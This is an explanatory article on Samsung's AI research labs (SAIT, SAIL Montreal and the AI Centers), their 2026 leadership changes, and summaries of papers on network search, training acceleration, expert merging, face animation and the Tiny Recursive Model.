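# Samsung's AI research laboratories: SAIT, its Montreal lab and the Samsung AI Centers

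## How Samsung's AI research is organised

Samsung Electronics does its long-range AI research in two separate organisations. The Samsung Advanced Institute of Technology (SAIT) belongs to the chip business and works on semiconductors, materials and future devices as well as AI. Samsung Research belongs to the consumer-products business and, from 2017 on, opened AI Centers in Asia, Europe and North America. Each organisation set up its own lab in Montreal. SAIT's lab there, SAIL Montreal, produced the Tiny Recursive Model, a small puzzle-solving program from 2025 that is Samsung's best-known recent result in AI research.

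### Chips and consumer products

Samsung Electronics has two divisions, each with its own chief executive. Device Solutions (DS) makes chips, and Device eXperience (DX) makes nearly all of Samsung's consumer products. SAIT is part of the chip division, according to Asia Business Daily's *Quantum Scholar and Former Harvard Professor Hongkeun Park Makes His First Appearance* (January 2026). That division earns most of Samsung's profit. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 107.44 trillion won (about $80 billion), and Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics names new heads of memory, mobile businesses* that 106.5 trillion of it came from semiconductors.

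SAIT's interest in AI follows from its role in the company. In 2019 Sungwoo Hwang, then the institute's deputy head, described AI as a "seed technology" for system semiconductors, the chips that process data instead of storing it. When the Montreal lab moved into its present quarters, Samsung reported that Hwang expected it to help redefine the theory of AI over the following ten years. That timescale leaves room for research not aimed at a particular product.

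Samsung Research has a more practical brief. Samsung (2018) described it in May of that year as the advanced research hub of its "SET" business, the company's name at the time for finished products. In the same announcement, Samsung listed five properties it wanted its AI to have: it should centre on the user, learn continuously, be present everywhere as a background service, help without much prompting, and protect safety and privacy. All five concern how products such as phones and refrigerators should work for their owners. Samsung expected household devices to produce large amounts of data about their users' lives, and wanted a common AI platform to turn those data into personalised services.

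### The seven AI Centers

Samsung Research opened seven AI Centers in less than a year. The first opened in Seoul in November 2017, and the second in Silicon Valley in January 2018. Centers in Cambridge, Toronto and Moscow opened within a week in May. Samsung held the opening ceremony for the sixth, in New York, on 7 September and announced the seventh, in Montreal, on 18 October.

| AI Center | Opening | Early head or research leads | Stated subject |
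|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | November 2017 | Geunbae Lee | No particular subject announced |
| Silicon Valley | January 2018 | Larry Heck | No particular subject announced; Heck's own field was virtual assistants |
| Cambridge | 22 May 2018 | Andrew Blake | Human behaviour, emotion recognition, communication with users |
| Toronto | 24 May 2018 | Larry Heck | Core AI technologies, with Canadian universities |
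| Moscow | 29 May 2018 | Dmitry Vetrov and Victor Lempitsky | Computer vision, basic algorithms |
| New York | 7 September 2018 | Daniel D. Lee | Robotics |
| Montreal | October 2018 | Gregory Dudek | Robotics, connected objects |

Samsung staffed the centers largely by hiring or borrowing well-known academics and laboratory directors. Blake had run Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge and done early work on the theory of computer vision, and Maja Pantić of Imperial College London cooperated with the new center. For New York, Samsung paired Lee, a roboticist, with H. Sebastian Seung, who works on AI that draws on neuroscience (Samsung, 2018). Seung also became Samsung's chief research scientist. Heck was the exception, a Samsung executive who led the Silicon Valley and Toronto centers at the same time.

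Russian mathematics drew Samsung to Moscow. Vetrov came from the Higher School of Economics (HSE) and Lempitsky from the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology. HSE described Vetrov's field as deep learning combined with Bayesian methods, which attach probabilities to a model's conclusions to show how uncertain they are. According to Samsung Innovation Campus' *Samsung Launches AI Center in Russia*, the center's work was also meant to serve robotics and driver assistance.

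In its May 2018 announcement, Samsung also set a target of about 1,000 advanced AI researchers worldwide by 2020, and it repeated the number when it opened the New York center. Neither announcement included a current head count, so it is hard to judge how large an expansion Samsung planned or whether it ever reached the target.

The centers' openings are much better documented than their later history. The firmest evidence from 2026 concerns North America, where Samsung appointed a new head of what it now calls its North America AI Center in September. That month it also held its eighth annual technology forum at Samsung Research America in Mountain View, California (Jo, 2026, *Samsung outlines AI, robotics vision at Silicon Valley forum*). No center had the name "North America AI Center" in 2018. It could be a merger of some or all of the continent's four centers, or the Silicon Valley center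 under a broader title. It is unclear whether Toronto, New York and Montreal still operate as separate sites. The current status of the Seoul and Cambridge centers is also unconfirmed, though there is no sign that either has closed.

The status of the Moscow center is the most doubtful. Samsung suspended shipments to Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not stop its research there at once. In June 2023, Leave Russia, a campaign site that tracks which foreign companies have withdrawn, recorded that Samsung was still running a research and development center in Moscow and working with state scientific institutions. The entry did not name the AI Center, and Samsung may have had other research staff in the city. It is unknown whether the AI Center still exists in 2026.

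### SAIL Montreal and its host

SAIT's Montreal lab grew out of work with Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, Montreal's academic institute for deep learning. Deep learning is the branch of AI that most current systems use, and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for helping to develop it. He and SAIT had collaborated on learning algorithms since 2014 and had published three papers by 2019, when SAIT moved the lab into Mila's building.

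Mila said the Montreal lab would occupy 2,000 square feet and have about twenty researchers within five years, in a building that already housed almost 350. Simon Lacoste-Julien, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila, became the lab's head. He called the arrangement, a company lab inside an academic institute, the first of its kind in the world. He also promised that all of the lab's research would follow open-science principles, with results shared for the benefit of society.

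*Multiple Research Scientist Positions at Samsung SAIT AI Lab Montreal, within Mila!* (Lacoste-Julien, December 2019) advertised permanent posts in an "academic-style research lab" whose mission was to understand deep learning better, and did not mention a product.

Samsung and Mila described the lab's research differently. Mila announced that the lab would do fundamental research on speech recognition, machine translation and the understanding of text. Samsung emphasised unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in data that nobody has labelled, and generative adversarial networks. These are pairs of networks trained against each other, in which one produces imitations of real data, such as photographs, and the other learns to distinguish the imitations from the originals. Samsung connected this work to AI that runs on a device instead of a distant server, and to its own competitiveness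 in chips.

The two lists probably differ partly because they had different audiences. Timing may also play a part, since Eunsoo Shim, the Samsung executive whom Mila quoted, described speech and translation as expertise the earlier collaboration had already produced. Neither list is now an especially good guide to Lacoste-Julien's own research. His recent papers deal mostly with optimisation (the mathematics of how models learn) and causality.

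Samsung's announcement makes its aims for an open lab fairly clear: it intended to send research staff from the chip business to Montreal over time and to use the lab as a training base for AI researchers. A lab that publishes its results gives its owner little exclusive knowledge, but it lets the owner's engineers work near some of the best people in the field. It also makes hiring easier, since many good researchers want to keep publishing. On that reading, the promise of open science was part of the bargain with Mila, and Samsung gave up less by making it than it might seem.

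Bengio's connection with Samsung was a research collaboration, and neither announcement indicates that Samsung employed him or that he ran the lab. Samsung quoted him as an outside partner who was pleased with the trust that had built up on both sides, and in the same text it mentioned similar work with Yann LeCun of New York University and Richard Zemel of the University of Toronto. Lacoste-Julien does link the two institutions. In November 2026 his Mila profile still listed him as part-time head of the SAIT lab and as associate scientific director of Mila. It also listed seven visiting researchers from SAIT among the people he supervises, which is not a count of the lab's staff but is good evidence that the lab was still active.

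### New leaders and a turn to robots

In November 2025, Samsung replaced the heads of both research organisations, putting Hongkun Park in charge of SAIT and Janghyun Yoon in charge of Samsung Research (Samsung, 2025).

Park became head of SAIT on 1 January 2026, succeeding Young Hyun Jun, who had run it while also heading Samsung's chip division. Park had been a professor at Harvard since 1999, where he held chairs in chemistry and physics, and had done joint research with SAIT for much of that time. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Retains Younghyun Jeon as Memory Chief* listed his intended subjects as quantum computing and neuromorphic semiconductors, chips whose circuits imitate how nerve cells work.

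SAIT was once strong in quantum research but cut it back sharply as it concentrated on semiconductors. It began to rebuild that research only in 2025, reportedly on the instructions of Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong. At his first public appearance in the post, in January 2026, Park said that Samsung was considering several kinds of quantum hardware and algorithm and had not decided where to invest. His stated priorities are devices, and they do not include the kind of learning algorithms that SAIL Montreal studies. This need not change anything for the lab, but it suggests that the lab is now a small part of its parent institute's interests.

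Yoon's background is in products. He previously ran Samsung's venture-capital arm, and before that he was responsible for software platforms in the mobile business, including Samsung's Tizen operating system and the software that connects household devices. He leads Samsung Research and is also chief technology officer of the consumer-products division. His keynote at the Mountain View forum in September 2026 was about what new products might come from combining AI with robotics.

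The appointment at the North America AI Center fits the same plan. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung hires Stanford AI scholar to lead its AI development*, identified the new head as Juan Carlos Niebles and described the hire as a shift of strategy towards "physical AI", the industry's term for software that lets a robot perceive its surroundings and act in them. Robotics was already the announced subject of Samsung Research's New York and Montreal centers in 2018, but it now has a higher rank within the company. 고 (2026) reported in *보스턴다이내믹스 출신까지 영입···삼성이 그리는 로봇 큰 그림* that in July 2026 Samsung gathered its robotics teams into a new office directly under the chief executive and planned to add research bases abroad.

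A larger reshuffle in late November 2026 left the heads of SAIT and Samsung Research in place. *삼성전자 2027년 사장단 인사 명단* (정, 2026), published on 20 November, lists the president-level changes. They include new heads for the memory, mobile and System LSI (chip-design) businesses and a new chief technology officer for the chip division, but no new head for either research organisation. Roh Tae-moon, the head of the consumer-products division, gave up direct control of the mobile business but kept the robotics office.

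Four days later Samsung promoted two of the engineers behind its humanoid robot, one of them for work on walking and whole-body control. The division's youngest new executive was a 38-year-old specialist in training data at Samsung Research, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자 DX 인사 키워드는 '체질전환'…로봇·AI 인재 전진 배치*.

The reorganisation that took effect on 1 December reached further into Samsung Research. In the Korean daily Financial News, 김 and 임 (2026), *삼성전자, CTO 직속 헬스AI그룹 신설…로봇·AI 선행연구도 재편*, first reported a new Health AI Group directly under the chief technology officer and a rearrangement of early-stage research on robots and AI. According to IT之家's Chinese summary of that report, *三星成立直属CTO的健康AI研究小组，推动可穿戴设备创新* (2026), Samsung Research replaced its system of labs with groups. Han Chang-woo leads the group for physical AI, and Lee Gyeong-hun leads the one for agentic AI, which is software that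 breaks a user's goal into tasks and carries them out with other programs. The health group is to develop analysis for watches, rings and similar devices at the research stage, work that Samsung had mostly left to its mobile business. It is not yet clear how the overseas AI Centers fit into the new groups.

*삼성전자, 메모리 개발체제 일원화…시스템LSI '전략마케팅실' 부활* (박, 2026) described changes to memory development and chip sales on 26 November but did not mention SAIT. As far as the public record shows, therefore, the upheaval of late 2026 did not affect SAIL Montreal.

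### Basic vocabulary

All these labs base their research on neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, written as numbers, into an output through many layers of simple calculations. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, applies another simple function, and passes the results to the next layer. The multipliers are among the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. To train a network, they run a program that compares its outputs with the desired ones over many examples and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They compare trained models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule.

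## Research projects from Montreal, Cambridge, Moscow, Toronto and New York

Samsung's labs in Montreal and Cambridge have published methods that reduce the computation needed to design, train and run neural networks. The Moscow center attracted most attention for a program that animated a person's face from a few photographs. Four papers from 2019 to 2026 show what these researchers tried and how well their results have held up. None comes from the Toronto or New York centers, so they don't show what those centers work on now.

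### Ranking network designs before training

Before training a neural network, someone has to decide how many layers it will have and how they connect. In neural architecture search, a program makes this decision by generating many candidate designs and looking for the most accurate one. The search is slow because measuring a design's accuracy normally means training it, which can take hours or days.

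In *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2021), Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues tested scores that can be calculated before any training. All four authors worked at the Samsung AI Center in Cambridge, and one, Nicholas Lane, also worked at the University of Cambridge.

They took most of their scores from research on pruning, the removal of unimportant parameters from a network. A pruning method rates the importance of each parameter. The Cambridge researchers added up these ratings over the whole network and used the total to rate its design. For most of the scores, the program gives the parameters random starting values, passes one small batch of data through the network, and calculates how strongly the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. The most reliable score, called synflow, needs no data at all:

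$$S = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of the network's parameters, and $L$, which replaces the usual error, is the product of all the parameters. Most of these scores are meant to indicate how easily a network will train, but the researchers did not try to explain why each one works or fails.

Their main test used NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 image-recognition networks whose accuracy after full training is already known. They compared each score's ranking of the networks with the ranking by actual accuracy, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. On a standard set of small photographs, synflow reached 0.74, and a vote among three scores reached 0.82. EcoNAS, an existing method that trains reduced versions of the networks for a short time, reached 0.61. The paper's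 abstract uses this comparison, which slightly favors the new method, because the researchers also found a better setting for short training that reached 0.80. But the vote needed only three batches of data, while the improved short training needed about a thousand.

The scores did much worse on three other collections, one of them made up of speech-recognition networks that the researchers had built themselves. On these three, synflow's correlation was between 0.34 and 0.38. Another score, which had come close to synflow on the first collection, fell to −0.38 on the speech networks, so it tended to rank worse designs above better ones.

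Even a weak ranking can save a lot of training, since a search needs only a good shortlist. NAS-Bench-101 contains more than 423,000 designs, and 12 of the 64 that synflow ranked highest were among the most accurate 5%, compared with about three expected from a random choice of 64. When the researchers used synflow to rank 3,000 random designs and trained the best-ranked first, they reached 94.22% accuracy after training 34 networks, compared with 140 for the best earlier method.

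Scoring without training predates Samsung's work on it, and *GreenMachine* (2024) traced it back to 2018. The same paper noted that such methods still lacked a theoretical analysis. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) collected 13 of these scores for comparison on 28 tasks and described the best way to combine them as largely unknown. The Cambridge center continued the work with the University of Warwick in *Exploiting Network Compressibility and Topology in Zero-Cost NAS*, by Xiang, Hunter and colleagues. Some newer research has a program devise the scoring formula instead of borrowing one from pruning. *ZAPS* (2026) still cites the Cambridge paper.

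### Predicting parameters to shorten training

Many researchers train networks with Adam, a rule that calculates each small correction to the parameters from the recent history of the training run. Parameters often drift in a fairly predictable direction, so a program can try to estimate their later values and skip some training steps.

Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*, built a predictor of this kind called NiNo. Boris Knyazev and Simon Lacoste-Julien listed SAIL Montreal as an affiliation, while their three co-authors listed only Mila and Montreal universities. NiNo works in a cycle:

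1. Adam trains the network for 1,000 steps, and the program keeps five snapshots of the parameters, taken 200 steps apart.
2. The program represents the network as a graph. The points are neurons, the units that make up a layer, and the lines between them are parameters. Each line carries the parameter's five recorded values.
3. A second neural network, trained in advance, combines information from connected neurons and predicts how every parameter will change.
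4. The program moves the parameters to their predicted values, and Adam takes over again. The jumps are long at first and become shorter as training nears its end.

The graph is the main advance on earlier predictors, which treated each parameter separately. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, does not change what a network computes, and a graph naturally reflects this. Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, are harder to represent because they divide some of their layers into separate parts called heads, and swapping neurons between heads can change the output. Earlier graphs did not account for this. NiNo saved 37.1% of the training steps on average with an uncorrected graph and 48.9% with a corrected one.

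The researchers trained NiNo on records from 1,000 small networks doing four tasks, then tested it on those tasks and five new ones. They counted the steps each network needed to match the performance that Adam achieved alone. NiNo cut the number of steps by 44% to 57%, and the reductions were nearly as large on the new tasks as on the familiar ones. The predictor adds little computation because it runs only once every 1,000 steps.

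Some of this gain is possible without a neural network, since extending a straight line through each parameter's past values saved 27.3% of the steps on average. The best competing predictor, which the researchers had improved themselves, saved 39.8%.

NiNo's performance on large models is less clear. The networks in the nine tasks had at most 3.4 million parameters. On larger transformers, the saving fell to about 40% at 7 million parameters and about 15% at 29 million. It then rose to about 30% on a 111-million-parameter model built like Meta's Llama 3, but that design differs from the others in too many ways to isolate the effect of size. The paper doesn't test NiNo on models with billions of parameters, the size of many current language models.

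Knyazev and Lacoste-Julien had earlier worked with Doha Hwang on predicting parameters for networks that recognise images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs (*Can We Scale Transformers to Predict Parameters of Diverse ImageNet Models?* (2023)). That project aimed to supply parameters for networks of many designs, whereas NiNo follows a single network through its training. *LoGAH* (2024) extended parameter prediction to transformers with 774 million parameters.

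### Removing experts from large language models

The Montreal lab's 2026 work on language models concerns the memory they need after training. Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts. Each of their main layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight at a time, so it needs about as much computation as a small model, but all its experts have to stay in memory.

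One remedy is to delete the experts that contribute least. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, did this with a method called REAP, which rates expert $i$ as follows:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$$

$X_i$ is the set of tokens that the router sends to the expert, $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives the expert for token $x$, and $\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$ is the size of the expert's output. An expert scores highly if it has a large effect on the layer's result whenever the router uses it.

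Deleting an expert discards what it has learned. *REAM* (Jha, Hashemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) merges experts instead, to preserve some of that knowledge. Two of the six authors listed Samsung affiliations, Knyazev at the Montreal lab and Min-Joong Lee at an AI center in South Korea. The other four listed Mila, and some also listed a Montreal university.

REAM first passes sample text through the model and records what the experts do. It ranks the experts with REAP's formula and keeps the highest, for example 96 of 128. Each retained expert, in order of importance, then absorbs up to 16 of the non-retained experts most similar to it, until none are left. In this example there are only 32 to absorb, so a few retained experts can absorb them all, leaving most of the others unchanged.

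To merge a group, the program matches neurons that have similar parameters and respond similarly to the sample text. It averages the matched neurons, giving more important experts more weight, and removes the absorbed experts from the router's list of choices. It then runs the text through the merged layer again before moving to the next one, so that later merges reflect earlier ones. The process takes about an hour and a half for Qwen3-30B and involves no further training.

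The researchers removed a quarter of the experts from four models and tested them on following instructions, mathematics, science questions and programming. These are the average scores on six tests:

| Model | Uncompressed | REAP | REAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 70.9 | 68.6 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 72.9 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 72.9 | 70.7 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 77.1 | 71.9 | 73.9 |

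REAM's lead on Qwen3-30B comes from a single test of 30 competition mathematics problems, on which REAM scored 60% and REAP 50%, a difference of three problems. REAP was slightly ahead on the other five tests combined. The paper acknowledges that the mathematics test's small size makes its scores variable. On the three larger models, REAM leads by about one point even without that test.

REAM also depends heavily on the sample text. For Qwen3-30B, the researchers tried ten mixtures of general text, mathematics and code, and reported each method's result with its best mixture. REAM's average score was 69.8 with the best mixture and 47.7 with the worst. Someone compressing a model might not know in advance which mixture will work.

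An outside test in November 2026 favoured deleting experts (REAP) over merging them (REAM). Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, compared the two methods at Hostinger, a web-hosting company, on five tasks from its own products. They compressed two models, including Qwen3-30B, by a quarter and by half. REAP was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and REAM in two. When compressed by a quarter, Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its original quality on writing tasks under REAP and 62.5% under REAM.

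On the longest task, writing marketing emails, compression mostly damaged the form of the answers. Compressed models produced invalid data formats or broken page layouts, or did not stop generating text. On another task, many of the failed non-English answers copied an English opening phrase from the instructions. Deletion caused losses too. Even under REAP, the share of acceptable short descriptions fell by 13 percentage points on Qwen3-30B.

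Rasymas and Kvedaras used their own adaptation of REAM's code, with four documented changes, and a single set of sample text for each model. A better mixture of text might have helped REAM. But their conditions were closer to ordinary use than those of the Montreal tests, and the one other independent comparison they knew of also found REAM slightly worse than REAP when a quarter of the experts were removed. For now, deleting experts looks safer than merging them for a company that needs to shrink such a model.

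Their results also show how much an average benchmark score can miss. For example, none of the six tests in the table measures whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests, so good scores are not evidence that compression preserved the model's safety training.

### Cheaper models and small devices

The Montreal lab's other work also often aims to make neural networks more efficient. Its public code page, SamsungSAILMontreal, includes LayerMerge, a 2024 project that makes networks shallower by removing and merging whole layers. The page also has a basic toolkit for "learning to optimize", in which a neural network learns the rule for training other networks.

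The papers contribute less to Samsung's aim of running AI on phones and other small devices. Qwen3-30B occupies 61.1 gigabytes in its usual format, and removing a quarter of its experts would still leave more than 45 gigabytes, far too much for a phone. REAM is therefore mainly useful on servers, at least without further compression. NiNo reduces the computation needed to train a model but not its final size. The Cambridge scores could help engineers design a separate network for each type of device, because each search needs little enough computation to be repeated. However, the paper measured accuracy and the computation used in the search, not performance on phones.

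### Animating faces from photographs

The Moscow center's best-known paper also reduced the data and training time needed for its task, animating a person's head. In 2019, the most realistic programs needed several minutes of video or a large set of photographs, and hours of training for each new person. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models*, Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues (2019) used only a few photographs, or even one. All four authors belonged to both the Samsung AI Center in Moscow and the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology.

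Their system represents a facial expression by landmarks, points that mark features such as the eyes and mouth, joined by coloured lines. It consists of three networks:

- The embedder turns pictures of a person into a list of 512 numbers that describes the person's appearance but not the pose.
- The generator takes those numbers and a drawing of the landmarks, and produces a picture of the person in that pose.
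- The discriminator judges whether a picture looks real and fits the landmarks. Training it against the generator makes this a form of generative adversarial network.

The researchers first trained all three networks on videos of many people. In each training step, the embedder received eight frames from one video, and the generator had to reproduce another frame from its landmarks alone. This taught the system what human heads have in common. To add a new person, the system calculated the 512 numbers from the available photographs and used them as the starting point for a short extra round of training. With 32 photographs, that round took about four and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

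To test realism, the researchers showed people three pictures of the same person, two real and one generated, and asked them to find the fake. They picked it out 46% of the time when the system had learned from one photograph, 39% of the time with eight photographs, and 33% of the time with 32, which is no better than random guessing.

Those figures come from a version trained on a large collection of videos. In an earlier comparison using a smaller collection, people spotted this system's fakes about 62% of the time and those of two rival systems between 71% and 85% of the time. The rivals did better on some automatic measures of image similarity, but the researchers argued that these measures correspond poorly to what people notice.

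The chance-level result applies to still pictures only 224 pixels across. It does not show that viewers would have been fooled by video, where unnatural movement can give a fake away. The landmarks also did not record where the eyes were looking. When the movements came from a different person, the shape of that person's face affected the animated head, making it look less like its subject.

Members of the same center later worked on MegaPortraits (2022), a system that animates a single portrait at high resolution. Biometric Update described its videos as eye-catching but "by no means undetectable".

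The 2019 system drew wide attention because its demonstrations included a moving Mona Lisa. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the researchers also animated single photographs of Marilyn Monroe and Albert Einstein. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher, called the technique "another step in the evolution" of deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people (Biometric Update's *Samsung researchers develop method of creating deepfakes from minimal source data*).

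The paper's conclusion discusses faked video mainly as a technical matter. According to the conclusion, making a convincing "fake" of another person would first require correcting the mismatch in face shape, and many uses, such as video calls, only require people to animate their own faces.

Egor Zakharov, the lead author, addressed the worries more directly in the description of the demonstration video. According to Stranger Dimensions' *Weird Science* (2019), he compared the technology to Hollywood's special effects, which have gradually become available to everyone. Dazed reported that he also emphasised the good it could do. The comparison with special effects is reasonable on falling costs, but film studios usually work with actors who have agreed to take part, while a system that needs only one photograph can animate people without their consent and possibly without their knowledge.

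Misuse is a prominent issue only in the Moscow project. None of the four papers is about AI safety or interpretability (research into how a model reaches its outputs), but four papers are too few to indicate how much Samsung's labs have published on either subject.

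## The Tiny Recursive Model and how it works

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a neural network that solves grid puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of SAIL Montreal introduced it in October 2025 in the single-author paper *Less is More*. Its best versions have only 5 to 7 million parameters. TRM makes up for its small size by running the same two layers hundreds of times to improve a draft answer. Unlike a language model, it takes a grid of symbols and returns another grid. It needs a separate training run for each kind of puzzle.

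### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

TRM is a simplified version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a puzzle solver with 27 million parameters that the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published in June 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks of four layers each. The first is meant to work out details and runs more often than the second, which is meant to plan. Each network keeps a latent state, a list of numbers that serves as its working memory and can't be read as text. In the published experiments, the first network ran twice and then the second ran once, and the model went through this cycle two times.

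The design imitates the brain, where some regions work on longer timescales than others. Wang and colleagues compared the trained model with the mouse cortex. The slow network's state used about three times as many dimensions as the fast network's, and similar measurements in mice gave a ratio of about 2.25 between higher and lower regions. They acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational.

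HRM's other main idea is deep supervision. After each pass through the two networks, the training program scores the answer against the correct one and adjusts the parameters. It then starts another pass on the same puzzle from the latent states the previous pass produced, so the model learns to improve on its earlier results. Each puzzle gets up to 16 passes.

HRM became widely known for scoring 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of a puzzle collection that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Every puzzle follows a different rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who took the original private test scored 97% and 98%.

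ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then tested which parts of HRM mattered. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* attributed most of the gain to deep supervision, the repeated, supervised improvement of the answer. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary, deep supervision raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while using the two-level recursion instead of an ordinary network raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0%. HRM also used more computation than the ordinary network, which may explain part of that difference.

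Most of the benefit from the improvement steps came during training. A model trained with up to 16 steps scored over 15 percentage points higher than one trained with a single step, even when both used only one step at test time.

These results could mean that recursion within a step helps little, or that HRM's version was poor. Jolicoeur-Martineau set out to show that a better version could help much more.

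### The algorithm

TRM works with three quantities:

- $x$ is the question, such as an unsolved Sudoku grid, converted into numbers.
- $y$ is the current answer, in the same numerical form.
- $z$ is the latent state.

The program can translate $y$ back into a grid by choosing the most likely symbol for each cell. The same method doesn't produce a meaningful grid from $z$. In the paper's Sudoku example, it turned $y$ into the model's solution but $z$ into a jumble with digits repeated in the same row.

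Jolicoeur-Martineau realised that HRM's two states already played these roles, since the slow network's state was the current answer. Seen this way, the model needs $y$ to store its answer and $z$ to store how it reached that answer, but it doesn't need a hierarchy or an analogy with the brain.

One round of TRM consists of two kinds of update:

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \quad \text{six times}$$

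$$y \leftarrow f(y + z) \quad \text{once}$$

Here $f$ is a network with only two layers. HRM had a separate network for each kind of update, but TRM uses $f$ for both. The input includes the question $x$ only when $f$ should refine $z$, not when it should revise $y$, so the presence of $x$ indicates which update to make.

A full improvement step goes as follows:

1. The program runs two rounds without recording what it would need to adjust the parameters.
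2. It runs a third round and records everything.
3. It compares the resulting answer with the correct one and adjusts the parameters.
4. It carries $y$ and $z$ over to the next step, for up to 16 steps.

Each round calls the network 6 + 1 = 7 times, so a step of three rounds takes 21 calls. Since each call passes through two layers, a step is equivalent to a network 42 layers deep. Sixteen steps take 336 calls and amount to 672 layers, compared with 384 for HRM, yet TRM stores the parameters of only two layers.

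### Dropping the fixed-point assumption

The training program adjusts the parameters using a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Calculating a gradient through a long chain of network calls takes a lot of memory because the program has to store the intermediate results of every call. HRM saves memory by calculating the gradient through only the last call of each network, two calls out of six.

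Wang and colleagues justified this shortcut with a theorem about fixed points. A latent state has reached a fixed point $z^*$ when another call of the network leaves it unchanged. The program can then calculate the gradient without going back through the earlier calls:

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $I$ is the identity matrix (the matrix equivalent of the number 1), and $J$ describes how a small change in the state before a call affects the state after it. Calculating the inverse takes a lot of computation, but it equals the infinite sum $I + J + J^2 + \dots$, and HRM keeps only the first term, an approximation called the one-step gradient.

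The theorem applies only if the state has settled, and Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that HRM's probably hadn't. HRM makes only four calls before it applies the shortcut. Wang and colleagues had supported the assumption with a graph from a much longer run, but even in that run both states were still changing.

TRM calculates the gradient through all seven calls of its last round, so it doesn't need a fixed point. The first two rounds are still useful because deep supervision trains the network to improve whatever answer and latent state it receives. Calculating the gradient through the full round takes more memory, and training ran out of memory when Jolicoeur-Martineau raised the number of $z$ updates per round from six to twelve.

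Another experiment used existing software to push the state to a fixed point, so that the assumption would hold. Training slowed and accuracy fell, which suggests that reaching a fixed point isn't essential to this kind of model.

### Deciding when to stop

If HRM spent all 16 steps on every puzzle during training, it would get through fewer puzzles in the same time. It therefore learns to estimate the values of stopping and continuing, and moves to a new puzzle when stopping looks better. During training, the whole model has to run a second time at each step to estimate the value of continuing.

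TRM has a single halting signal, an estimate of the probability that its current answer is correct. During training, the program moves on to the next puzzle when this estimate passes one half. Using a single signal removes the need for the second run and did not reduce accuracy. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the model without early stopping, it did significantly worse on new puzzles. At test time, the model takes all 16 steps.

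### What each design choice contributes

Jolicoeur-Martineau measured the effect of these choices on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection that Wang and colleagues assembled from easy puzzles and some that Sudoku enthusiasts consider exceptionally hard. A good conventional solving program guesses and backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle in this collection, compared with 0.45 times for a recent set of handmade puzzles. Models train on 1,000 puzzles, and Jolicoeur-Martineau tested TRM on 423,000 others. An answer counts only if the whole grid is correct.

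The table shows the accuracy of the complete model and of versions with one feature changed:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete TRM | 87.4% |
| HRM's stopping method | 86.1% |
| Separate networks for $z$ and $y$ | 82.4% |
| No averaging of parameters | 79.9% |
| Four layers, with three updates of $z$ per round | 79.5% |
| $z$ split into six states | 77.6% |
| Self-attention | 74.7% |
| Two rounds, with two updates of $z$ in each | 73.7% |
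| One state in place of $y$ and $z$ | 71.9% |
| One-step gradient | 56.5% |
| HRM, for comparison | 55.0% |

The gradient has by far the largest effect. With HRM's one-step gradient, TRM loses nearly all its advantage over HRM. The other effects are smaller, though most are still substantial. They can't be added together, because their sum would far exceed the total difference between the two models. The paper gives one figure for each version and no measure of variation between training runs, so the 1.3-point difference between the stopping methods means little.

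Greater depth does not explain TRM's lead over HRM. When Jolicoeur-Martineau ran HRM with more recursion, its best score was 62.3%, at twice the depth of the complete TRM. The shallowest TRM in the same comparison scored 63.2%. TRM got slightly worse when its depth went well beyond 42 layers.

In the table, "averaging" means that the program uses a running average of the parameters' recent values, which keeps training stable when there are few examples. Self-attention is the part of a transformer that lets each position in the input collect information from the others, with weights that depend on the content. The complete Sudoku version replaces it with simpler layers whose weights are the same for every puzzle. This probably suits Sudoku because the same row, column and block always constrain a given cell.

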